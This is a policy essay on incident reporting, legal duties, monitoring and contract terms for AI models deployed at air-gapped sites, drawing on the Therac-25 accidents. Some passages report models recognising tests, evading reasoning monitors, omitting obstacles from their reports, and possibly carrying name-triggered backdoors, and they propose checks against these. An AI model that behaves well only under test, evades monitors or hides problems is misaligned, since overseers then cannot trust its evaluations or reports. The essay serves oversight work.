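AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the first accident there and couldn't reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, retraced the steps with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered the code for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to electrons. If an operator did this within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, the software missed the change and kept some of the X-ray settings. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will. AECL couldn't reproduce it until he explained that the data had to be entered quickly.

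A developer trying to reproduce an AI failure from a written report may have the same difficulty, because nobody may have thought to write down the detail that matters. The operator's memory was especially valuable because records and equipment were often unavailable. At Marietta the printout of treatment data was switched off, and during the first Tyler accident the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

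The error was also in an older machine, the Therac-20, but it hurt nobody there because separate protective circuits stopped the beam. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever new students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same error. Similarly, a report that a filter blocked a dangerous answer from an AI model could alert developers to the risk at sites with a weaker filter.

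### Why reports need pooling

Suppose 40 isolated sites run the same model, and a serious fault occurs at each site once every 20 years on average, which is probably longer than a site will keep the model. Across all 40 sites, the fault occurs about twice a year.

People often begin to suspect the machine after a second case. Hager took the Tyler machine out of service and began his own investigation after the second overdose. The Yakima staff recognised their first overdose only when they had another a year later. In the example, a site would wait 40 years on average for its second case. If the cases are independent, the chance that any of the 40 sites has two in a given year is only about 5%. A developer that receives every report has a 59% chance of getting at least two in the first year, and a 91% chance within two years.

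Pooling reports also brings in many unrelated complaints. If each site reports five other problems a year and the developer sorts them into 20 broad categories, each category gets about ten reports. Two more would go unnoticed, since a category that averages ten gets 12 or more in about three years out of ten anyway. With 200 narrow categories, the average is one report, so two extra are much easier to notice. The developer should supply the list of categories, with examples, so that sites use it consistently.

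The developer then has to warn the other sites. Therac-25 users learned most of what they knew about the accidents from one another, and at their first group meeting they complained that AECL, the manufacturer, gave them incomplete information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape its switch open. The letter did not describe the defect or the danger, so the FDA ordered AECL to write again. An AI developer can explain a fault to its other customers without naming the site that found it.

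### What to report when the prompts are secret

The developer can learn a lot even from a report that leaves out the conversation in which the model failed.

| Item | What the customer writes | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version number, hash of the weights, and whether the customer has trained the model further | To find other sites with the same weights |
| Configuration | Versions of the filter and system instructions, hardware, settings, and any programs the model can run | To check whether only one combination fails |
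| Type of failure | What the model did, from an agreed list | To match reports from different sites |
| Severity | The harm done, the harm that was likely, and whether somebody caught it in time | To decide how quickly to warn others |
| Frequency | The number of failures and of similar requests | To estimate how often the fault appears |
| Reproduction | An invented prompt that causes the same failure, and how often it does so | To study the fault on its own copy |

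The last item takes the most work. Suppose a model leaves a safety warning out of its summary of a classified maintenance manual. Staff could make a harmless example like this:

1. They save the original prompt, the settings and the exact versions of everything in use.
2. They run the prompt 20 times to see how often the warning disappears, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.
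3. They replace the names and numbers with invented ones and run it again.
4. They change the subject, for instance from a missile to a coffee machine, but keep the layout and length.
5. They cut the document in half, keep the half that still causes the failure, and repeat until nothing more can go.
6. A security officer checks the result and releases it.

If the failure stops after one of these steps, staff undo that step, which may also point to the cause. A failure that stops when they change the length may come from the model losing track of long documents. One that stops when they replace a project's name may be a backdoor that the name triggers. Staff can tell the developer that the failure depends on a name without saying which.

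The developer should run the example more than once before deciding that it works properly. If a prompt causes a failure 20% of the time, ten runs have an 11% chance of missing the failure, and it takes 14 runs to get that chance below 5%.

Some failures can't be reproduced with a harmless prompt. A model that gives accurate instructions for a nerve agent may refuse or make mistakes when the subject changes, and a report on the real prompt would itself be dangerous. For these failures, the developer needs cleared staff who can look at the original.

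These reports have no widely agreed format. NIST includes incident monitoring in a practice it considers crucial to confident use of AI, but Rao and colleagues quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. A draft template for reports to European authorities comes closest to a common format. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the template has five main sections and should give authorities across the EU comparable data. A developer could use the same headings for its customers' reports so that nobody has to write up an incident twice.

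### How many incidents go unreported

When the Therac-25 accidents began, US law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. In November 1989 the head of GAO told Congress that this system might not spot or prevent problems with medical devices. Leveson and Turner cite a GAO study which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. In 1990 Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals.

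The GAO figure is old, and it combines deaths with malfunctions that may have harmed nobody, so we can't use it to predict how many AI incidents customers would report. But even moderate under-reporting would undo much of the benefit of pooling. The table shows this effect for the 40 sites, where the fault actually appears twice a year.

| Share of cases that sites report | Reports a year | Average wait for three reports |
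|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1.5 years |
| Half | 1 | 3 years |
| One in ten | 0.2 | 15 years |
| One in a hundred | 0.02 | 150 years |

The Therac-25 accidents suggest several reasons why people don't report. Doctors at the Marietta hospital had never seen so large an overdose and didn't recognise it. Operators were used to harmless error messages, and a therapist at one clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had stopped paying attention to malfunctions, having learned in training that the safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. Leveson and Turner also say that fear of lawsuits and lost business keeps the public from learning much about engineering mistakes.

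Secrecy adds another obstacle at an isolated site, because staff need permission to report an incident. Staff who use a language model every day are also likely to get used to its small mistakes. A developer that hears nothing from a site can't tell whether the model is working well or nobody is reporting problems. It could ask each site for a short quarterly report of the number of interactions and incidents, even when nothing has gone wrong, and call any site that didn't send one.

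### Legal duties in December 2026

A contract can require a customer to report incidents, but the law already imposes some reporting duties. These legal duties differ in whom they bind and in what event starts the reporting period.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Start date | If the developer can't see the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | The customer has to tell the provider |
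| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025 | The clock waits until the developer knows |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | 24 hours | 11 September 2026 | The clock waits until the manufacturer knows |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 1 January 2026 | The clock waits until the developer discovers the incident |

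### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in a power grid. An isolated model that helps programmers write code usually isn't high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that companies outside the EU have to comply if they sell high-risk systems there.

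*Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under the article, customers "may" provide this data, or it may come from other sources, so an isolated customer can comply while sending the provider very little.

Stricter duties apply to serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authority of the country where the incident happened as soon as it has established a likely link to its system, and in any case within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights under EU law. The provider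 must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

These periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer is the organisation using the system, here the isolated customer. If the period starts when the customer becomes aware, and its security officers take ten days to approve a message, the provider has five days left to meet a 15-day deadline and has already missed a two-day one. But the provider may send an incomplete first report, so a customer could agree in advance that staff may telephone the provider with the date, the model version and the type of harm, and leave the rest for later.

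The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and immediately report a serious incident to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it has to make the provider's report itself. It also has to stop using the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. This deals with much of the problem of an air gap, because the duty falls on the organisation that can see the incident. Police are exempt from sharing sensitive operational data, and banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

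A model's developer may not learn of an incident if the customer builds its own system. If a water company buys a language model, turns it into a tool that controls pumps, and puts the tool into service under its own name, the company is the provider. It then reports incidents to the authority, and Article 73 doesn't require it to tell the model's developer.

Corrective action is also harder across an air gap. Article 20 requires providers to fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and to inform deployers. A provider with no connection to the site can inform deployers by itself but cannot do the rest alone. Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident. Staff who want to go back to an older model after an incident should therefore copy the whole system first.

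### The postponement

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include the deployer's duties in Article 26, the logging requirements, and the provider's duty to correct or recall a faulty system.

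Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the rules that the EU postponed, so they formally started to apply on 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that decide which systems count as high-risk, so on the most natural reading, no provider yet has a system that it must report on. Customers certainly don't yet have to tell providers about incidents.

Many isolated systems will remain exempt from the Act even after 2027. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before those dates also exempts later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For private customers, the exemption could discourage updates, since new weights might count as a significant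 change and bring the system under the Act. An isolated site that keeps its old model avoids both the work of testing a new one and the Act's reporting duty.

The amendment also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it will report to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products. The AI Office can enter a provider's premises and copy its records, but other companies that use the system remain under national supervision. Anyone inspecting logs at a customer's isolated site would therefore normally have to come from a national authority. Industrial machinery will follow separate rules, which must reflect Articles 72 and 73 by August 2028.

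Guidance on all this is incomplete. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the postponement. The draft explains when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident, which matters a great deal to a provider that must wait for news from an isolated site. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

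### Military and national security systems

The AI Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers private contractors as well as armed forces. Many of the customers with the strictest air gaps are therefore outside the Act.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an interior ministry uses one isolated system for both counter-intelligence and ordinary policing, the policing probably falls under the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice, and that the Act doesn't do enough to resolve this. A developer selling to such a ministry should specify in the contract which uses count as national security and which as public security.

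### Developers of the most powerful models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the leading language models. Article 55 requires these developers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies whether or not anybody uses the model in a high-risk system. It has been in force since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment didn't postpone it.

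The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign it promise to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

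These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. An incident at an isolated site could therefore go unreported without the developer missing a deadline. The code partly makes up for this because developers are expected to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, and to make reporting easy for users and other companies. For an isolated customer, easy reporting could mean a telephone number and a named contact cleared to hear the details.

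Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect". Signing doesn't automatically put a developer in compliance with the Act, and developers that refuse to sign must still obey Article 55.

### Security flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. It will usually cover an air-gapped server, since the server connects to other machines on the site. The Act exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security and those designed specifically to process classified information.

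Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting their product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to the EU agency ENISA. A tampered model update would probably qualify, but a model that gives dangerous advice without being tampered with would not, because nobody has breached its security.

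The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how they can protect themselves. This helps isolated customers, who may otherwise not learn of a flaw until their next delivery. But the Act doesn't require customers to tell the manufacturer that they have been attacked.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

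California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Stolen or altered weights count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer whose weights were stolen from an isolated site might therefore have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days under the code of practice, but not to California.

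SB 53 doesn't require customers to tell the developer anything, so the 15-day reporting period never starts if news of an incident stays behind the air gap. Members of the public can report to the state directly, but secrecy laws may prevent an employee at a classified site from doing so. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which limits what a developer would have to report about a model on the Pentagon's networks even if it learned of an incident.

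## Who should oversee an isolated model, and on what terms?

Few laws yet require a customer to tell the developer what an isolated model has done, so the two sides have to set most of the oversight terms by contract. Some developers won't supply a model they can't supervise, while some customers insist on full control of any model they run. As a compromise, the customer or an independent body can take over the monitoring and testing that the developer would normally do.

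### The case for refusing

A developer usually knows more about its model than any customer does, because it trained the model and sees how it fails in other deployments. A developer that can't see its model in use is giving a powerful tool to people whose conduct it can't check. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023, treats being able to monitor and restrict use as a way for developers of hosted models to reduce harm.

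OpenAI's Pentagon agreement keeps its models off computers the company can't supervise. OpenAI says that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. It says it stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards weren't ready.

More than 3,000 Google employees made a similar argument in a letter about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Managers had assured them that the technology would not launch weapons, but they replied that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that Google declined to cancel the project but later chose not to seek follow-on contracts. The company now sells Gemini for Top Secret networks.

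Developers that refuse air-gapped deployment rarely refuse it for every model. OpenAI also publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models, which anyone can run without supervision. Its position is consistent if developers must supervise only models above a certain level of danger. On that view, a developer decides whether to refuse for each model, and the air gap is only one factor.

### The case for full customer control

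The operator of a power station answers for what happens there and understands the equipment. A supplier's engineer in another country can't judge whether it is safe to switch off an AI system during a storm. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight US and international partners, says that people, not their tools, are ultimately responsible for physical safety. It advises operators to agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what, to keep control of when AI features are on, and to ask whether a product can work without constant internet access.

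The Pentagon wants the legal right to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the original contractor. Trope traces this to older problems with military aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. In 2006 GAO reported that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data they needed to maintain some of their equipment, which limited their plans to save money. A military that can't change its own AI model could become just as dependent on one supplier.

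A right to change a model is less useful than a right to repair an aircraft. A mechanic can make a new part from the drawings, but an agency with a model's weights may lack the training data and experience to fix a fault, and could accidentally remove safeguards by trying.

Full control also leaves the customer to judge its own conduct. A power company has a strong reason to catch bad maintenance advice because it pays for the damage, but a police force or ministry has less reason to catch a use that harms only outsiders. Customer control therefore works best when the model's mistakes harm the customer itself.

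### What the customer would have to take over

US government agencies already have rules for testing the AI they buy. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-22, requires contracts that let an agency evaluate a system regularly, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has chosen itself and the supplier can't see, and the data must resemble the agency's real work as closely as possible. The supplier must provide the access and time for this.

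An air gap makes it easier to keep these tests secret, since questions that staff write on site stay there. Staff can also draw realistic questions from the site's own records. If a technician asked the model about a fault last year and the repair showed what was wrong, that question now has a known answer.

The workload depends on how many people use the model. If 100 technicians each ask ten questions a day for 250 days a year, they produce 250,000 interactions. The table is based on the assumption that the classifier flags one in 200 of them.

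| Task | Amount in a year | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read flagged conversations | 1,250 | 5 minutes | 104 hours |
| Read a random sample of the rest | 3,000 | 1 minute | 50 hours |
| Mark answers to quarterly tests | 6,400 | 1 minute | 107 hours |

This comes to 261 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's work, not counting time spent installing updates and investigating serious cases. The work needs at least two people, because a maintenance engineer can spot a wrong answer about a turbine but may not recognise the start of a cyberattack. M-25-22 asks agencies to form a team with a mix of skills, such as procurement, cybersecurity, privacy and law.

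Many customers could afford this but would struggle to find people who have evaluated a language model before. An independent body could share such people among several sites. At 261 hours a site, three full-time reviewers could cover about 20, and they would notice a fault that appeared only once at each. They would need clearance to enter. Somebody other than the customer, such as a regulator or an insurer, should choose them, since a reviewer who depends on the customer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

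Reviewers also need authority. At least one person at the site should be able to stop the model, reject an update or phone the developer without asking the manager whose work depends on the model. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for going back to a system without AI. For example, the site could agree to stop using the model for a type of repair after two dangerous answers in a month. Applying an agreed rule is easier for the reviewer than having to persuade the plant manager.

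### Gaps in the Pentagon's guidance

Even the Pentagon, which has its own evaluators, hasn't written all of these rules down. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI system that recommends targets through the documents a Pentagon team has to prepare. The system runs on site, with an intermittent connection or none. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary flight-planning software.

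| Concern | Guidance for the AI system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Much of it is in supplementary documents that a team may not find |
| Data | Partial | Rules for recording where training data came from and how good its labels are |
| Cybersecurity | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Maintenance over time | Partial | Triggers for retraining the model or approving it again |
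| Human oversight | Partial | A fixed point at which somebody checks that people can override the system |

The guidance was generally good enough for the flight planner, so the gaps are specific to AI. Lugo and Davis warn that a team might treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. If the targeting system failed, the team might also be unable to tell whether a bug, poisoned data or a tampered model caused the failure.

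One of the two authors made all the ratings, and the study covers planning documents, not real programmes. It may also be too generous, because it relies heavily on M-25-22 for the rules on monitoring a system after delivery. That memorandum excludes AI that is part of a national security system, which would almost certainly include a military targeting system. The intelligence agencies are exempt too. The US government's best rules for testing AI therefore don't bind the agencies with the strictest air gaps.

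### Tests that a model may recognise

Acceptance tests are less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested, because it might behave well only until the customer accepts it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest flagship, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

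OpenAI doesn't sell this model for air-gapped sites, but customers should assume that other advanced models may also be able to recognise tests. Customers can make this harder by reusing real prompts from the log, with the usual user names, formatting and spelling mistakes, and by mixing the tests into a normal day's work.

Reviewers can compare the model's answers to test questions with its answers to live requests. Suppose they find no serious failures in 3,000 test answers and six in 3,000 live ones. If the true failure rates were equal, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of all six falling among the live answers. The cause might be harmless, such as test questions that are too easy, but the customer would know not to rely on the test. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared in live requests.

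### Would refusal send customers to open-weight models?

If a developer turns a customer away, the customer can download an open-weight model instead, and then no developer has any oversight. How much the customer loses depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

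Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. All three compare publicly available models, and developers may have reached the same level earlier in private.

An air gap can cancel much of this lead, because closed models reach isolated sites late. Epoch AI dates the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, and the model was generally available on Google's air-gapped platform by 30 October, a delay of up to 164 days. A site that receives new closed weights once a year would trail the newest model by about 213 days on average. A site that imports the best open weights every quarter would trail by about 168 days, with 75 for delivery and testing and 93 for the lead itself.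 A developer with slow or restrictive terms may therefore give its customer an older model than the customer could download for free.

The gap between open and closed models may hardly matter for everyday work. Mozilla, which promotes open models, says that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. Refusal is therefore most likely to drive away customers with ordinary needs, who require the least supervision. Developers have the most bargaining power over the customers they most need to supervise, such as an intelligence service that wants the strongest model for cyber operations, because those customers would lose more by switching.

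Supporters of refusal can reply that many Western governments and utilities won't run a Chinese model, so the relevant gap for them is closer to six months. When a new model has a dangerous ability, even three months gives defenders time to prepare. Refusing also means there is one fewer copy of the weights to steal.

These are good reasons to withhold the most dangerous models, but the benefit is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Withholding a closed model with the same skill would no longer keep that skill from anyone.

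The open-weight argument also has limits. Selling a closed model to an isolated customer improves oversight only if the contract obliges both sides to do things that nobody would do for a downloaded model. If the contract doesn't require anyone to report incidents, test the model or install fixes, the customer is barely better supervised than with a download. An open-weight model may even be easier to monitor, because the customer can build its own probes.

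### An offline assistant for a power utility

Suppose a regional power company wants an assistant to answer its 100 technicians' questions about generators, using manuals and repair records that the company won't send outside. CISA's guidance includes a similar fictional case, in which an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets targets before buying, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. The power company should also set targets, and check whether a good search tool for its manuals would meet them.

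It then has to decide where to put the assistant. CISA explains that language models usually belong on the business side of a company, where they can work on data exported from the plant. A one-way link could copy repair records to an isolated server in the maintenance office. The assistant would have no connection to the controls, so even a badly behaved model couldn't operate a generator.

The assistant could still give a technician a convincing but wrong answer, such as one that leaves out the step that makes a cable safe to handle. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. The assistant should therefore show the manual page behind each instruction, and technicians should follow the approved written procedure for every safety step.

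The company should also check whether the assistant admits what it doesn't know. OpenAI found that in two tests its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. Staff can test for this by removing a manual and asking about the machine it describes. They should also do some repairs without the assistant, because CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

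The compromise works well for this use. The company can see most of the mistakes, bears their consequences, and can manage a few weeks of checking a year, so a developer has little reason to refuse.

#### If the assistant may act on equipment

The company might later want the assistant to change a generator's settings or open a circuit breaker. CISA urges caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It advises keeping a person in the loop, which here means an engineer approves each command. An engineer who has to approve 200 commands a shift will soon stop reading them, so the list of permitted commands should be short.

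Ordinary software outside the model should hold that list and reject anything not on it. Separate protective circuits should stop a dangerous action even if the software fails, as they did in the older Therac-20 radiation machine. The company would test the system on a simulator, then on real controllers disconnected from the plant, and only then on live equipment, and would repeat all three stages for new weights.

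Letting the assistant change settings itself brings little benefit compared with this work, because a technician who has read its advice can make the change in a few seconds. Until language models are much more predictable, a utility has a better case for keeping the assistant read-only.

#### If the model has dangerous cyber abilities

A general-purpose model may have abilities the company never asked for. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Behind the air gap, a model this capable could help a disgruntled employee attack controllers that haven't been patched in years. The developer wouldn't see the requests, and the company's own reviewers might not understand them.

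A maintenance assistant doesn't need such abilities, so the company should choose a weaker model and the developer should decline to deliver the stronger one. Some isolated customers have a good reason to want the stronger model, such as a team that looks for flaws in a national grid before attackers find them. These customers should have the developer's staff or an independent evaluator working on site, and the weights should stay on sealed hardware that the supplier takes back when the work ends.

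### Clauses for the contract

The table lists possible terms for the three versions of the utility's assistant. The periods are starting points for negotiation and don't come from any standard.

| Clause | Reads and answers only | May act on equipment | Has dangerous cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update interval | Urgent filters within 7 days, new weights at least once a year | The same, but new weights stay read-only until they pass all three stages of testing | Urgent filters within 3 days; if one is late, the model may not run programs |
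| Local monitoring | A named reviewer reads flagged conversations and a random sample | The site also logs every command and who approved it | An outside reviewer on site reads flagged conversations daily |
| Incident notice | Each side tells the other within 72 hours | Within 24 hours, and the model returns to read-only | The same day, and the site stops the model |
| Test access | The customer may test any version with secret questions | The developer also supplies a copy for the simulator | An independent evaluator tests the model before delivery |
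| End of support | 12 months' notice, then up to 6 months without fixes | Control of equipment ends on the last day of support | The model stops on the last day of support |
| Deletion | Two people sign a statement covering every copy and backup | The same, once the plant has run safely without the model | The supplier removes the machine and destroys the backups |

The *update interval* has to bind both sides: the developer promises to produce fixes, and the customer promises to install them or explain in writing why it hasn't. Epoch AI's Firefox test is a reason to set a short interval for ordinary software too, because a fix that is public but not yet installed can reveal the vulnerability to an attacker. Vought encourages agencies to require that a supplier return to the old version if a new one performs worse, and to ask for notice of new features. An isolated customer needs that notice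 before the disk arrives, so staff know what to test.

For *local monitoring*, the contract should name a person and a deputy, and state how long the site keeps its logs. It should also list the thresholds at which staff must stop the model or reapprove it, since Lugo and Davis found that even the Pentagon's guidance lacked them.

The contract should require *incident notice* from both the developer and the customer. CISA says a supplier should tell customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice, even without an attack. The customer should notify the developer early enough for the developer to meet any legal deadline. The contract should also say whether the developer may train on the incident records it receives. M-25-22 forbids suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's private data without the agency's explicit consent, and many private-sector customers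 will want the same protection.

*Test access* should include the right to share results with a regulator and other customers. M-25-22 provides only part of this right, by forbidding suppliers to block an agency's internal discussion of the results. It also requires contracts to describe the supplier's own tests, which helps customers avoid repeating them. Since 11 March 2026, agencies have also had to add terms on whether language models are truthful and ideologically neutral, which gives them more to check, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

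*End of support* is the clause an isolated customer can most easily ignore, because the old model keeps working. M-25-22 tells agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them retire a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. It also tells them to ensure they can keep what they need to operate and monitor the system for as long as necessary. A utility should ask for the same, including the last version of the filter and the tools for reading the logs.

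Deletion should cover weights that the customer has trained further, since they still contain most of the developer's model. It should leave the logs intact so that staff can trace repairs that relied on bad advice.

The developer also needs a remedy if the customer breaks these terms. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract if that happened. But Trope explains that the standard disputes clause in Pentagon contracts requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved, so a developer might have to keep supplying a customer it believes is misusing the model. Commercial contracts seldom contain such a rule, which gives a developer more freedom with a utility. The developer could withhold the next model until the utility resumes monitoring, while still sending safety fixes for the current one, because withholding those would put the plant's workers at risk.
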